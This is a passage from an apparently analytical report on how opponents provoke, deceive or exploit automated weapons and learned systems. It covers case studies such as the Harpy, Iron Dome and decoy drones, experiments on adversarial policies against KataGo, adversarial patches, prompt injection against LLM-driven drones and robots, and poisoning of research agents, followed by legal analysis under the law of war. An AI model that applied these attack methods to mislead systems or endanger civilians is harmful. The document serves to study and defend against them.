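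People choose the area and launch the Harpy, which then selects which radar to attack. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) cites the newer Harpy NG as an example of an existing autonomous weapon that can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Limits on where it can fly give its owner some control, but whoever approved the area in the morning may know little about what an opponent has moved into it by the afternoon.

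Sharkey objects that the Harpy can't tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. The example is hypothetical, and Sharkey does not report that anyone has put a radar on a school to attract a Harpy.

A radar on a school roof is a hypothetical case very similar to the launcher in the yard. The database protects the owner's radars but has no entry for the pupils. If the radar is real and the opponent wants the weapon to strike, this is provocation. The opponent could also use a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar, which would combine a decoy with provocation. That version might be more worrying because the opponent would lose almost nothing when the weapon destroyed the transmitter, as with the cheap launcher in the worked example.

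An opponent that only wants to protect its air defences can more easily switch a radar off or put a decoy in an empty field. It would need the school only if it wanted the weapon to kill people there, or hoped the school would deter the owner from launching a Harpy.

### Iron Dome and large salvos

Iron Dome, the Israeli system described earlier, predicts where each rocket will land and saves its interceptors for those heading towards something worth protecting. To exhaust the interceptors, an opponent has to fire rockets that appear to be heading for such places, because the system ignores those it predicts will land in fields.

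The obvious way to counter Iron Dome is to fire many rockets at once. In May 2021, Hamas said it had launched 137 rockets at the cities of Ashkelon and Ashdod within five minutes. Armed groups fired more than 4,000 rockets from Gaza over the 11 days of that conflict, and Israel's military said Iron Dome had stopped about 90% of those it tried to intercept. On 7 October 2023, Hamas opened its attack on southern Israel with thousands of rockets within hours.

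Some rockets got through in each case, and some killed people, so large salvos can get past a selective defence. These cases don't show how many rockets got through because of the salvo's size, since an interceptor can also miss a rocket fired alone. The 90% figure doesn't measure this either, because it excludes the rockets that Iron Dome deliberately ignored. The salvos also helped Hamas in other ways, such as forcing people into shelters while its fighters crossed the border.

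An operator supervises the system but has little time to consider each rocket. The rule works only if the owner knows which fields are empty. In the Negev desert, tens of thousands of Bedouin citizens live in villages that the Israeli state doesn't recognise, and the authorities had treated many of these places as open ground. After a rocket killed a Bedouin man near the town of Dimona in July 2014, residents and civil rights groups asked Israel's Supreme Court to order better protection. There is no sign that Hamas had aimed at the villages for this reason. The case still matters for counter-fire, because a weapon meant to hold its fire near civilians would need the same kind of map, and if that map had the same gaps, the weapon would not take these residents into account.

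### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has routinely mixed cheap decoy drones, which carry little or no explosive, with the Shahed-type attack drones it sends against Ukrainian cities and power stations. The two can look much alike on radar. Defenders who fire at a decoy use up ammunition and may reveal their position, but if they hold fire, they risk letting an armed drone through.

The numbers in Ukraine are far larger than in any of the earlier cases. Ukraine's air force counted 810 drones, including decoys, on the night of 6–7 September 2025, which was then a record, and said it had shot down or jammed 747. Its counts for all of 2025 total more than 50,000 long-range drones. Late that year, it often reported in its bulletins that about 60% of the drones were Shahed-type and the rest were decoys and other models.

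The defenders stopped 747 of 810 drones, or 92%, but this rate counts a harmless decoy the same as a drone with a warhead. If 40% of the drones that night were decoys and the defenders stopped every one of them, they stopped only about 87% of the others. Russia chooses how many easy targets to send, and an air force that judged itself by the overall rate would have a reason to chase them. This would be another example of Goodhart's law.

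Ukraine's defences depend heavily on human crews, including teams with machine guns on trucks, and those crews must decide which targets justify an expensive missile. The decoys therefore mainly show how an opponent can exploit a rule that people follow under pressure. A fully automatic defence that fired at everything resembling a Shahed would have the same problem and could run out of ammunition sooner.

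Firing at drones can also endanger people on the ground. During the night of 9–10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones, some of them unarmed decoys, entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot several down. Nobody was hurt, but a house in the village of Wyryki was badly damaged. A Polish minister later said that the cause was most likely a missile from one of the defending aircraft.

This case comes about as close to provocation as any in this section, because an opponent's cheap drones led a defender to damage a home on its own side. But a pilot fired the missile, it apparently malfunctioned, and there is no evidence that Russia expected it to hit a house. An opponent hoping for that result would have very little control over where the missile landed, whereas an opponent who draws counter-fire chooses where the owner will fire.

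### False orders and the flash crash

The clearest case of deliberately exploiting automated systems comes from the stock market, where exchanges record every order. Many trading programs use the number of offers to buy and sell to predict where prices are heading. A trader can place large sell orders, wait for the programs to lower their prices, and cancel the orders before anyone accepts them. Traders call this spoofing too, and it fits the meaning used here because the trader feeds the programs false data, but it also relies on predicting how they will respond.

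Navinder Sarao, a London trader working from his parents' house, was charged by US prosecutors over the market crash of 6 May 2010. According to the criminal complaint, his program kept up sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million for about two hours that day. They made up 20% to 29% of the visible sell orders in one important market, and the program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

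The guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash, which prosecutors did not have to prove. In their first report, in 2010, regulators had blamed a different event. They found that an investor's automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs had then reacted to the sale and to one another. Scharre notes that the investor could have set the program to take price and time into account, but didn't.

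Five years later, one regulator's head of enforcement said that Sarao was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance" that had helped bring about the crash. But the imbalance was only one of several conditions. Prosecutors said he cancelled the orders at 1:40 p.m. Chicago time, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, which makes it harder to put most of the blame on him. His orders may well have weakened the market by then, but independent researchers have mostly pointed to a combination of causes.

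The programs responded to false orders without a person approving each trade, so in that respect the case is closer to a fully autonomous weapon than anything else in this section except the Harpy. It shows that someone with modest resources can work out how automated systems react and profit from it repeatedly, without breaking into them. It also shows how much evidence it takes to establish what happened. Investigators had a time-stamped record of every order and a defendant who admitted his intent, but they still couldn't agree on how much of the damage he had caused. Investigators of a strike on an apartment building would be unlikely to have either kind of evidence.

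### Why there is no public case involving civilians

Decoys and large salvos are easy to find in the record, but cases of an opponent redirecting an automated weapon onto civilians are not. This difference has three plausible explanations, which have very different implications for future weapons.

Opponents may rarely want to trick an automated weapon into killing civilians. Most of the opponents in these cases had a more immediate aim, such as getting trucks through or keeping a radar intact. Those who did want return fire to kill civilians could try to provoke human crews, who have been around for much longer than automated weapons. But the statistical studies suggest that armed groups sometimes benefit when the other side kills civilians, so it would be unwise to assume that nobody is interested.

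Secrecy could hide some cases. An owner has little reason to announce that an opponent tricked its weapon, and the technical data that would prove it are usually classified. The opponent would want to publicize the deaths, but not to explain how it had arranged them. Outsiders could take the strike for a mistake, since automated weapons also make mistakes that no opponent planned, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. But the cause of such a strike is easier to hide than the strike itself. If automated weapons had often fired at launch sites in crowded neighbourhoods, there would probably be more unexplained cases.

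The most convincing explanation is that owners have seldom given an opponent the opportunity. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why early automated air defences such as the Phalanx raised relatively few concerns. They stay in one place, so the operator knows roughly where they will fire. The operator is beside them and can switch them off if something changes. They respond to simple targets, mainly projectiles in the sky. An opponent can get past such a weapon or make it waste ammunition, but would find it hard to direct the weapon's fire at a particular building.

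Igloo White directed bombs at the ground, but officers chose the aiming points and most of the trail ran through remote jungle. The Harpy has neither of the first two limits that Kayser and Pletsch describe, because it moves around and attacks far from its operator. Its target is simple, but an opponent can put that target almost anywhere. Civilians may have been protected from it so far because few armies use such weapons, those armies have used them sparingly, and radars are usually at military sites.

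A weapon that automatically destroyed rocket launchers would remove more of these limits. It would fire at a point on the ground that the opponent had chosen, often kilometres from its operator. The lack of known cases involving today's air defences is therefore weak evidence that such a weapon would be safe. To get better evidence, an army would have to have people try to provoke the weapon in tests before an opponent did.

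## Experiments: what opponents can make learned systems do

In a laboratory, an opponent can face the same machine thousands of times while researchers record every move. The experiments in this section used simulated robots, game programs, image-recognition software and language models, and none tested a weapon that destroys launchers. In the experiments most like the apartment-building case, the opponent can win only through its own behavior, because it can't alter the machine's code or sensors.

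### Robots that fell over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained policies to beat one particular opponent in simulated contests between robots. A policy is a system's learned way of choosing what to do next. Other researchers had already trained the robots for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze one robot's policy and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps. The attacker could play as many matches as it needed and see what the robot did, but it had no access to the robot's neural network.

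In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of matches, while an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of matches, so the runner's losses weren't simply due to never having encountered a blocker on the ground. The researchers also hid the attacker's position from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of matches, though it did worse against an ordinary blocker, which now won 78% instead of 47%. So the runner had been losing because of how it reacted to the attacker's position. Information that helped it against ordinary opponents also gave the attacker a way to manipulate it, and an extra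 sensor on a weapon could have the same drawback.

The attack worked better in some games and against some opponents than others. In sumo, where a robot loses if it falls, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One trained robot fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. The attacker also did much worse in a version with four-legged robots, whose simpler bodies gave it fewer ways to confuse its opponent.

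When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new attacker had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its way.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots weren't very good at their sports, so a more capable system might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

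The researchers assumed what they call grey-box access, meaning that their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but couldn't see the network's weights. In a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got the program to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much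 stronger than the best human players.

The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Human amateurs could beat the attacker easily, so it hadn't won by being good at Go. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move. On a good home computer, that much search takes over an hour per move.

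A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. The expert then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Without further training, the attacker also beat two other superhuman programs, but only in 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

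Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A weapon could likewise work well for years if nobody looked hard for the situation in which it fails.

### Defending against the next attacker

KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won 47% of games after more training against the improved program.

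In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer. When KataGo examined 512 positions per move, a new attacker won 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. Another attacker, using the ring trick, still beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though that version examined 65,536 positions per move.

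The researchers also tried nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program learned to resist. The final program beat nearly all the earlier attackers when it had some time to search. The researchers then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the training had made attacks harder. A different attacker, which took more computing to train, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.

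Finally, they built a Go program on another type of neural network to test whether the original design caused the weakness. An attacker beat it in 78% of games, again using a ring of stones.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that a fixed attack is easy to defend against. However, new attackers keep finding variations. Human players see most of these as the same trick with the stones arranged a little differently, and can avoid the others once they have learned to avoid one, but the programs had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

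*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests attacks by third parties who share an environment with the system but aren't its opponents. In the video game StarCraft II, simply retraining the attacked system was again a poor defence. A weapon's owner would have trouble noticing such an attack if it came from people who seemed uninvolved in the fighting.

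*GPT-Red* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training language models against an automated attacker that learned alongside them. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads. As training went on, the models became steadily better at resisting attacks kept out of their training. In the hardest test in Go, by contrast, researchers trained a new attacker against the finished program. A good score on held-out attacks doesn't show how a model would do against an opponent who studies that specific model.

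Owners can look for weaknesses in the same way. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained game-playing system does badly. MADRID is faster than the methods that beat KataGo because it doesn't need to train an attacker first.

### Mistakes and bad objectives

KataGo's objective is to win, which is what its users want, and the attackers make it lose. Under Rule A, the weapon is pursuing its objective when it fires into the yard, so training it to resist tricks would not protect the residents. The yard is therefore a case of adversarial Goodhart, while the ring of stones is closer to an ordinary blunder that an opponent has learned to induce.

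The contests also include no one in the residents' position. In the robot games and in Go, the attacker gains only when the other side loses. To study provocation, researchers could add civilians to a simulation and reward the attacker when return fire hits those civilians. Against Rule A, the attacker would presumably learn to launch from the yard, and the weapon's owner could discover this before fielding it.

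The Go results are more directly relevant to Rule B, which depends on a count of the people near the launcher. If a learned system does the counting, an opponent can try to make it miscount.

### Deceived cameras

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye et al., 2018) is the best-known demonstration that a physical object can fool an image classifier. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a standard classifier label it a rifle from most angles, though people still saw a turtle. They had full access to the classifier, which was far weaker than today's systems.

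The turtle is a false target. Recent work on aerial images has focused more on hiding real targets, usually cars. The detectors in these studies give each possible object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and normally report the object if its score is above 0.5.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used images from a camera overlooking a side street. A detector trained on images from that street gave cars an average score of 0.96, which fell to 0.14 when an attacker who knew the detector added a printed-style pattern to the cars in the images. With other defences, the score under attack was between 0.14 and 0.30. With the paper's own defence it was 0.62, so the detector would still have reported many of the cars. That defence blacks out the background in some training images and puts random patches on the cars, which teaches the detector to rely on features that are harder to disrupt.

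The researchers also printed patterns and put them on real cars. The detector with the new defence scored 0.75, compared with 0.01 for one with no defence, but the attacker had designed these patterns without knowing about the defence. When the researchers varied the attack on digital images and let the attacker use knowledge of the defence, the defended detector's score fell to 0.48, just below the usual cut-off. As in Go, the defence looked better before the attacker adapted to it, though the main digital test used only 63 images of one street.

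Physical conditions also make attacks harder to plan. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared several arrangements of printed patterns, assuming that the attacker knew everything about the detector. The best arrangement in simulation cut the detector's confidence by about 86%, but a different one worked best outdoors, so an opponent who tested only on a computer would have chosen a less effective arrangement.

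If an opponent hides a launcher from a weapon, the weapon doesn't fire, and the people nearby are safer for the moment. Hiding the people would be worse, and under Rule B an opponent could also gain by faking their presence. These two studies show that a detector's high score on ordinary images is a poor predictor of its score when someone is trying to fool it. They tested cars, so they don't show how easily an opponent could hide or fake people.

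### Signs, sensor reports and planted text

Language models can now interpret camera images or reports and select a machine's actions, so an opponent may be able to mislead the machine with ordinary words.

*CHAI* (2025) describes attacks on drones and vehicles that use models of this kind. In one scenario, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts up a sign meant to make the model identify the crowded roof as the safe one. In another, police send a drone to look for a missing patrol car, and the attacker puts an image on a decoy car to mislead the drone. The landing scenario resembles provocation in that the attacker wants the machine to go where the people are.

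*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested defences in an easier setting, using a robot that sorts objects. The attacks were 20 written messages in three layouts, and some messages posed as orders from someone in authority. Warning the model about such messages was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A second verification step was 85% to 100% effective, and covering up all text before the model saw the image was 100% effective. The last defence works because the robot can do its job without reading signs, so it wouldn't carry over to a counter-fire weapon, which can't ignore launchers.

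False sensor data can cause trouble even after the defender suspects an attack. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, studied a group of civilian drones that collect data from sensors on the ground. A language model reads the sensors' reports and decides which ones the drones should visit, so an attacker who falsifies the reports can redirect the drones. One response stopped the attacker from controlling the schedule, but raised the total cost by 74% or 79% compared with no defence, depending on which detector triggered it. That would have helped an opponent who only wanted to disrupt the operation. A separate safety check detected none of the attacks, yet reduced the cost they caused by 37.5%. Limits on what a weapon may do could similarly help even when its owner can't recognise the trick.

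*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) simulates a situation closer to base defense. Teams of language models guard a perimeter against intruding drones. Some tests add a bird and two civilian drones that approach the same way the intruders do, and others disguise the intruders as birds. The disguise resembles spoofing because it is meant to get an intruder past the guards. Testing provocation would also require an intruder that benefits when the guards attack a civilian drone.

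#### Decision aids

If an officer asks a decision aid whether people still live in an apartment building, and the software looks for the answer online, an opponent could post that everyone has left. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested a civilian version of this attack on systems that search the web and write reports. Some of the reports included text planted by an attacker. Checking the finished reports for anything odd didn't help, because a poisoned report differed less from the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions differed from one another. An officer who checked only whether the report sounded plausible would probably miss the planted text too.

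There is little sign of a ready solution. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for gathering intelligence from public material, found no paper proposing a method specifically for detecting content generated to deceive those tools.

The closest test of military decisions is *WARBENCH* (2026), in which Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Some involved human shields or military targets beside protected buildings. They scored each recommendation from 0 to 1 for tactical quality, then replaced some facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible.

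False reports did more damage than missing ones. The best model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when 40% of the information conflicted, but only to 0.74 when the same share was removed. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction, where a careful officer might have asked for another look. When information was missing, they often relied on what was left. For example, if a scenario still gave troop numbers but no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians, they often just compared the numbers.

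Li and colleagues placed the false reports at random. An opponent would choose the reports that mattered most and could probably do the same damage with fewer. But the score measures tactics, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more civilian deaths. Three language models did the scoring, using checklists written by experts in military law, and one of the three was also the top-scoring model in the test. All nine models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may handle contradictions better.

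*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares different models' tolerance for civilian harm in target selection. Owners need to know this tolerance before they rely on a model, but an opponent with access to the same model could also measure it. If the tolerance were stable, it would work much like the threshold in Rule B, and the opponent could choose launch sites where the expected civilian harm is just below or just above it.

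Decoys can also waste a language model's effort. In *Perry* (2025), a model tried to break into a computer network and steal data. It succeeded in two of ten attempts on an ordinary network and in none of ten on each of three networks with decoys. The samples are too small for this difference to prove much, but the decoys' effect on the model's behaviour is much clearer, since they drew about 90% of its commands.

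### From thousands of games to a few rockets

Training the attacker that beat the patched KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years of computing on a single high-end graphics processor. The attacker could play against KataGo throughout its training. An armed group that exchanges fire with a weapon a few dozen times can't learn in the same way. It may lose a launcher and a crew in each attempt, and it sees only whether the weapon fired, not what its software calculated.

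An opponent with a copy of the weapon's software wouldn't face this limit. It could capture or steal a copy, or the owner might have built the weapon on a model anyone can download. The opponent could then use a simulation to look for weaknesses, although Woo and Lee's results suggest that some attacks that worked there would fail outdoors. The software would also have to stay much the same until the opponent was ready to attack. Gleave and colleagues think this is realistic, because engineers normally validate a safety-critical system and then freeze it so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults.

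Practising on a similar weapon might not prepare an opponent to defeat the real one. The KataGo attacker won at most 6.1% of its games against programs it hadn't trained on. That success rate would be poor for an opponent who risked an expensive launcher each time, though perhaps acceptable with cheap launchers. But once someone has found a weakness, others may be able to exploit it without a computer, as the Go expert did.

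An opponent can work out a simple hand-written rule with far less study. Suppose it wants to know whether a weapon always fires back or does so at random 60% of the time. Under the random rule, the chance of five responses in a row is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. An opponent that launched five times from its usual sites and saw a response each time would therefore have good reason to suspect that the weapon always fires back. It still wouldn't know whether the weapon behaves differently near homes, but it might learn that from the owner's public statements or from an earlier strike.

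The opponent also doesn't have to search for the weakness in Rule A, because it follows from the rule itself. The Go experiments are therefore a poor guide to how hard Rule A is to exploit, and probably overstate the difficulty. They are more useful for weapons that rely on learned judgement, where the owner may not know the weaknesses and an opponent would have to search for them.

### When no opponent is involved

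In all these experiments, someone set out to make the system fail. A system can also fail on its own by finding a way to score well on its objective that its designers didn't intend, which researchers call specification gaming. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that adapts during a war, learns to favour targets that seem important to the enemy's supplies, and eventually starts destroying bridges and power plants that civilians depend on. Like their weapon that attacks fireworks, this invented scenario illustrates how such a failure could happen, but they did not test how likely it is.

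The two problems differ in what happens without the opponent's trick. KataGo beats professionals in ordinary games but loses badly when someone sets up the ring. The imagined weapon would destroy power plants even if the enemy did nothing to encourage it.

If a weapon kept learning in the field, an opponent could shape its targeting rule as well as exploit it. For example, if the weapon were rewarded for each launcher it destroyed, and the opponent kept launching from yards, the weapon could learn to watch yards more closely and fire at them sooner.

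## Legal analysis: who answers for the deaths

If an automatic weapon fires at the launcher in the yard and kills eight residents, both sides may have broken the law of war, and neither side's breach excuses the other's. It is less clear whether an opponent who manipulates someone else's weapon also becomes an attacker, with an attacker's duties towards the people the weapon hits.

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which added rules on protecting civilians to the Geneva Conventions. The encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025, and the United States, Iran and Pakistan as having signed but not ratified. A later copy of the entry lists Israel, India and Turkey as not having signed. The treaty itself therefore doesn't bind the owners of C-RAM, Iron Dome or the Harpy.

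The Protocol also applies mainly to wars between states, whereas many of the opponents in the case studies were armed groups. But its core rules are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty and, in most cases, armed groups. Sari counts the duty to verify targets as customary law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats the rules on proportionality and precautions as customary too.

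### What the Protocol requires of each side

Article 51(7), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, prohibits using the presence of civilians to make a place immune from military operations, or moving civilians to shield military objectives. An opponent who parks a launcher in a yard because the residents might deter return fire breaks this rule.

An opponent who wants to draw return fire is not trying to make a place immune from attack. The article that bans shielding also mentions using civilians to "favour" military operations, but the most natural reading is that this is only one way of making a place immune. It is therefore doubtful that the ban covers provocation, even though provocation is arguably worse than shielding.

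Other articles fill much of this gap. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to try to move civilians away from military objectives, to keep those objectives out of densely populated areas, and to take other precautions for civilians under its control. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Neither duty depends on what the opponent hoped would happen. The word "feasible" leaves some room for argument. A group that can reach only urban ground, as in Gaza in 2009, might say it had nowhere else to launch from, but it would still have to explain why it chose an occupied yard over an empty lot.

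The owner can't use the opponent's breach as a defence. Under Article 51(8), violations of these prohibitions do not release the parties from their duties towards civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. Before attacking, planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the expected harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit.

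Most of these duties fall on whoever carries out an attack. The attacker's identity is usually obvious, but less so when one side owns the weapon and the other has arranged for it to fire.

### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) examines when an opponent who deceives an AI system takes on an attacker's duties. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and wearing patterned sunglasses is not violent, even if the pattern makes a weapon fire at the wrong person. Lawyers had already met this problem with cyber operations, which consist only of data, and many now treat such an operation as an attack if it has violent effects. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, adds that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, so that people are not held responsible for effects they could not have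 predicted. Kwik applies the same test to tricks against military AI.

Opponents can trick a system in two ways. They can show a trained system a pattern or signal that makes it misread the scene, as the 3D-printed turtle did. They can also poison its training data, perhaps adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger they can use later. Kwik then sorts the tricks by what the opponent wants from them.

An opponent can make the weapon fire at its owner's own forces, which is a military false positive, or at civilians whose deaths are useful to the opponent, which is a civilian false positive. Kwik imagines someone at a market handing out bags printed with a pattern that makes a perimeter gun shoot the villagers who carry them. The outcry might turn local people against the gun's owner or force the owner to retire a whole fleet of guns that otherwise work well.

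In an agnostic false positive, the opponent only wants the weapon to waste its shots and doesn't care whether they hit barrels, trees or people. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence that Britain fed Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect the real military targets and did not aim to have homes destroyed.

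In a false negative, the weapon fails to detect something it should fire at, for example because a pattern on soldiers' uniforms hides them from its camera. In a random drop, the opponent reduces the weapon's accuracy without aiming for any particular error. This is easier, and may be enough to make the owner stop trusting the weapon and stop using it.

| Strategy | What the opponent wants | Does Kwik count it as the opponent's attack? |
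|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon hits its owner's forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The weapon hits civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its shots on anything | If the opponent could reasonably foresee the harm |
| False negative | The weapon overlooks the opponent's forces | No, though a severe loss of military capacity might arguably count |
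| Random drop | The weapon makes more errors of any kind | If the opponent could reasonably foresee the harm |

An opponent who intends the violence is responsible for it. Otherwise, responsibility depends on the circumstances. If an opponent causes a weapon to detect tanks that aren't there, the wasted shots will probably hurt nobody in an open field, but in a town some of them can be expected to hit civilians. Someone who poisons training data is less likely to be responsible, because they usually can't tell when or where the owner will use the finished system. An opponent who uses a backdoor is the most likely to be responsible, because they decide when to trigger it.

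If the trick is an attack, the opponent must apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to whatever the owner's weapon then does. Someone who handed out the bags would be attacking civilians and might be guilty of a war crime. Someone who made the weapon fire on its owner's troops would have to consider who else was nearby, and perhaps wait until the street was empty. If the trick isn't an attack, the opponent doesn't have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, but must still take constant care to spare civilians. It may not, for instance, set off a weapon that will obviously fire indiscriminately in a crowded street.

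In either case the owner must keep checking that the weapon is reliable and step in if it becomes dangerous. Kwik limits this responsibility to tricks that the owner could foresee and identify.

No court or treaty has adopted this scheme. Kwik points out in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* that many states and commentators have warned that AI systems must withstand countermeasures, but few have examined how specific legal rules apply to the people who use those countermeasures.

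### The Oslo Manual and Boothby's parry

The Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding statement of a group of experts' views on the law of several new military technologies, is the nearest thing to an agreed text. Under its rule on hacking, a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for how it is used, to an extent that depends on how much control they have and for how long.

According to Kwik, the experts also distinguished three situations in which an opponent interferes with a weapon without fully controlling it. If the opponent knowingly makes the weapon strike a target or type of target that the opponent has chosen, the opponent takes over responsibility for the strike. The same is true if the opponent intends the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If the opponent only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the opponent may breach its duties of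 constant care and precaution, but the attacker's duties seem to stay with the weapon's owner.

Kwik disagrees about the opponent who foresees the harm without intending it. Even a careful owner often can't detect the pattern that fools the weapon until the weapon fires, so if the opponent has no duty to consider the civilians, nobody will consider them. The Manual leaves a similar gap when the two sides are fighting for control of the weapon, because the experts thought it might then be impossible to hold either side responsible.

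William Boothby, a retired senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, uses the term "parry" for interference that diverts an attack from its intended target without choosing a new one. He argues that an opponent who does this does not take on an attacker's duties, because they are not using the weapon as their own.

Kwik accepts this result where the consequences are very hard to predict. Boothby's and Kwik's tests would probably give different answers if an opponent deflected a missile to save its own headquarters, knowing that the missile would almost certainly land in a particular village. Boothby's test depends on whether the opponent meant to hit the village, while Kwik's depends on whether the opponent could foresee hitting it.

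Boothby returned to the subject in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that someone who takes complete control of a missile and uses it to cause harm has become the attacker. Deflecting a missile, he thinks, is hard to describe as an attack, and he leaves open the many cases in between. He also asks who would be criminally responsible if one side's AI had chosen the target and the other side's AI had diverted the weapon onto civilians, and he doubts whether criminal law could sensibly deal with such a case.

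### What the opponent answers for when the launcher is real

All three approaches concern weapons that someone has hijacked, deceived or deflected. In the yard, however, the launcher is real and the weapon identifies it correctly. In Kwik's terms this would be a true positive, a category his table doesn't include.

Kwik's test of foreseeable harm could still be extended to provocation. The opponent deliberately launches from a yard full of people, knowing that the weapon fires at every point of origin. The deaths are foreseeable, and the opponent wants them. Provocation therefore looks much like a civilian false positive, except that the opponent uses a real launcher instead of the printed bag in Kwik's scenario.

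However, Kwik's reason for shifting responsibility doesn't apply here. He wants the opponent to carry the attacker's duties because the owner often can't see the trick coming, but an owner who writes a rule to fire at every point of origin can easily foresee that somebody will launch from beside a house. The extension might therefore add to the opponent's responsibility, but it gives no reason to reduce the owner's.

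It would also reach too far if foreseeability were enough. Soldiers who shoot from a town can nearly always foresee return fire, from a machine or a human gun crew. If that made them attackers of the people around them, almost anyone defending a city would be attacking its residents. Article 58 of the Protocol addresses this situation by requiring defenders to keep away from civilians as far as feasible. A more defensible extension would cover only opponents who launch from the yard in order to get the residents killed.

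The Oslo Manual supports much the same conclusion, but only by analogy, because the opponent hasn't interfered with how the weapon works. The opponent arguably steered the fire to a place it chose, but the owner had, in effect, already agreed to fire wherever the opponent chose. If the experts' distinctions apply at all, an opponent who intends the civilian deaths answers for them as an attacker. An opponent whose truck has broken down in the yard answers at most for failing to take care and precautions, and one using the yard as cover answers at most for that failure and for shielding.

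By Boothby's reasoning, the weapon's owner remains the attacker, because the opponent hasn't diverted the fire and so hasn't parried it in his sense. The shell lands on the launcher, which is what the owner meant to hit.

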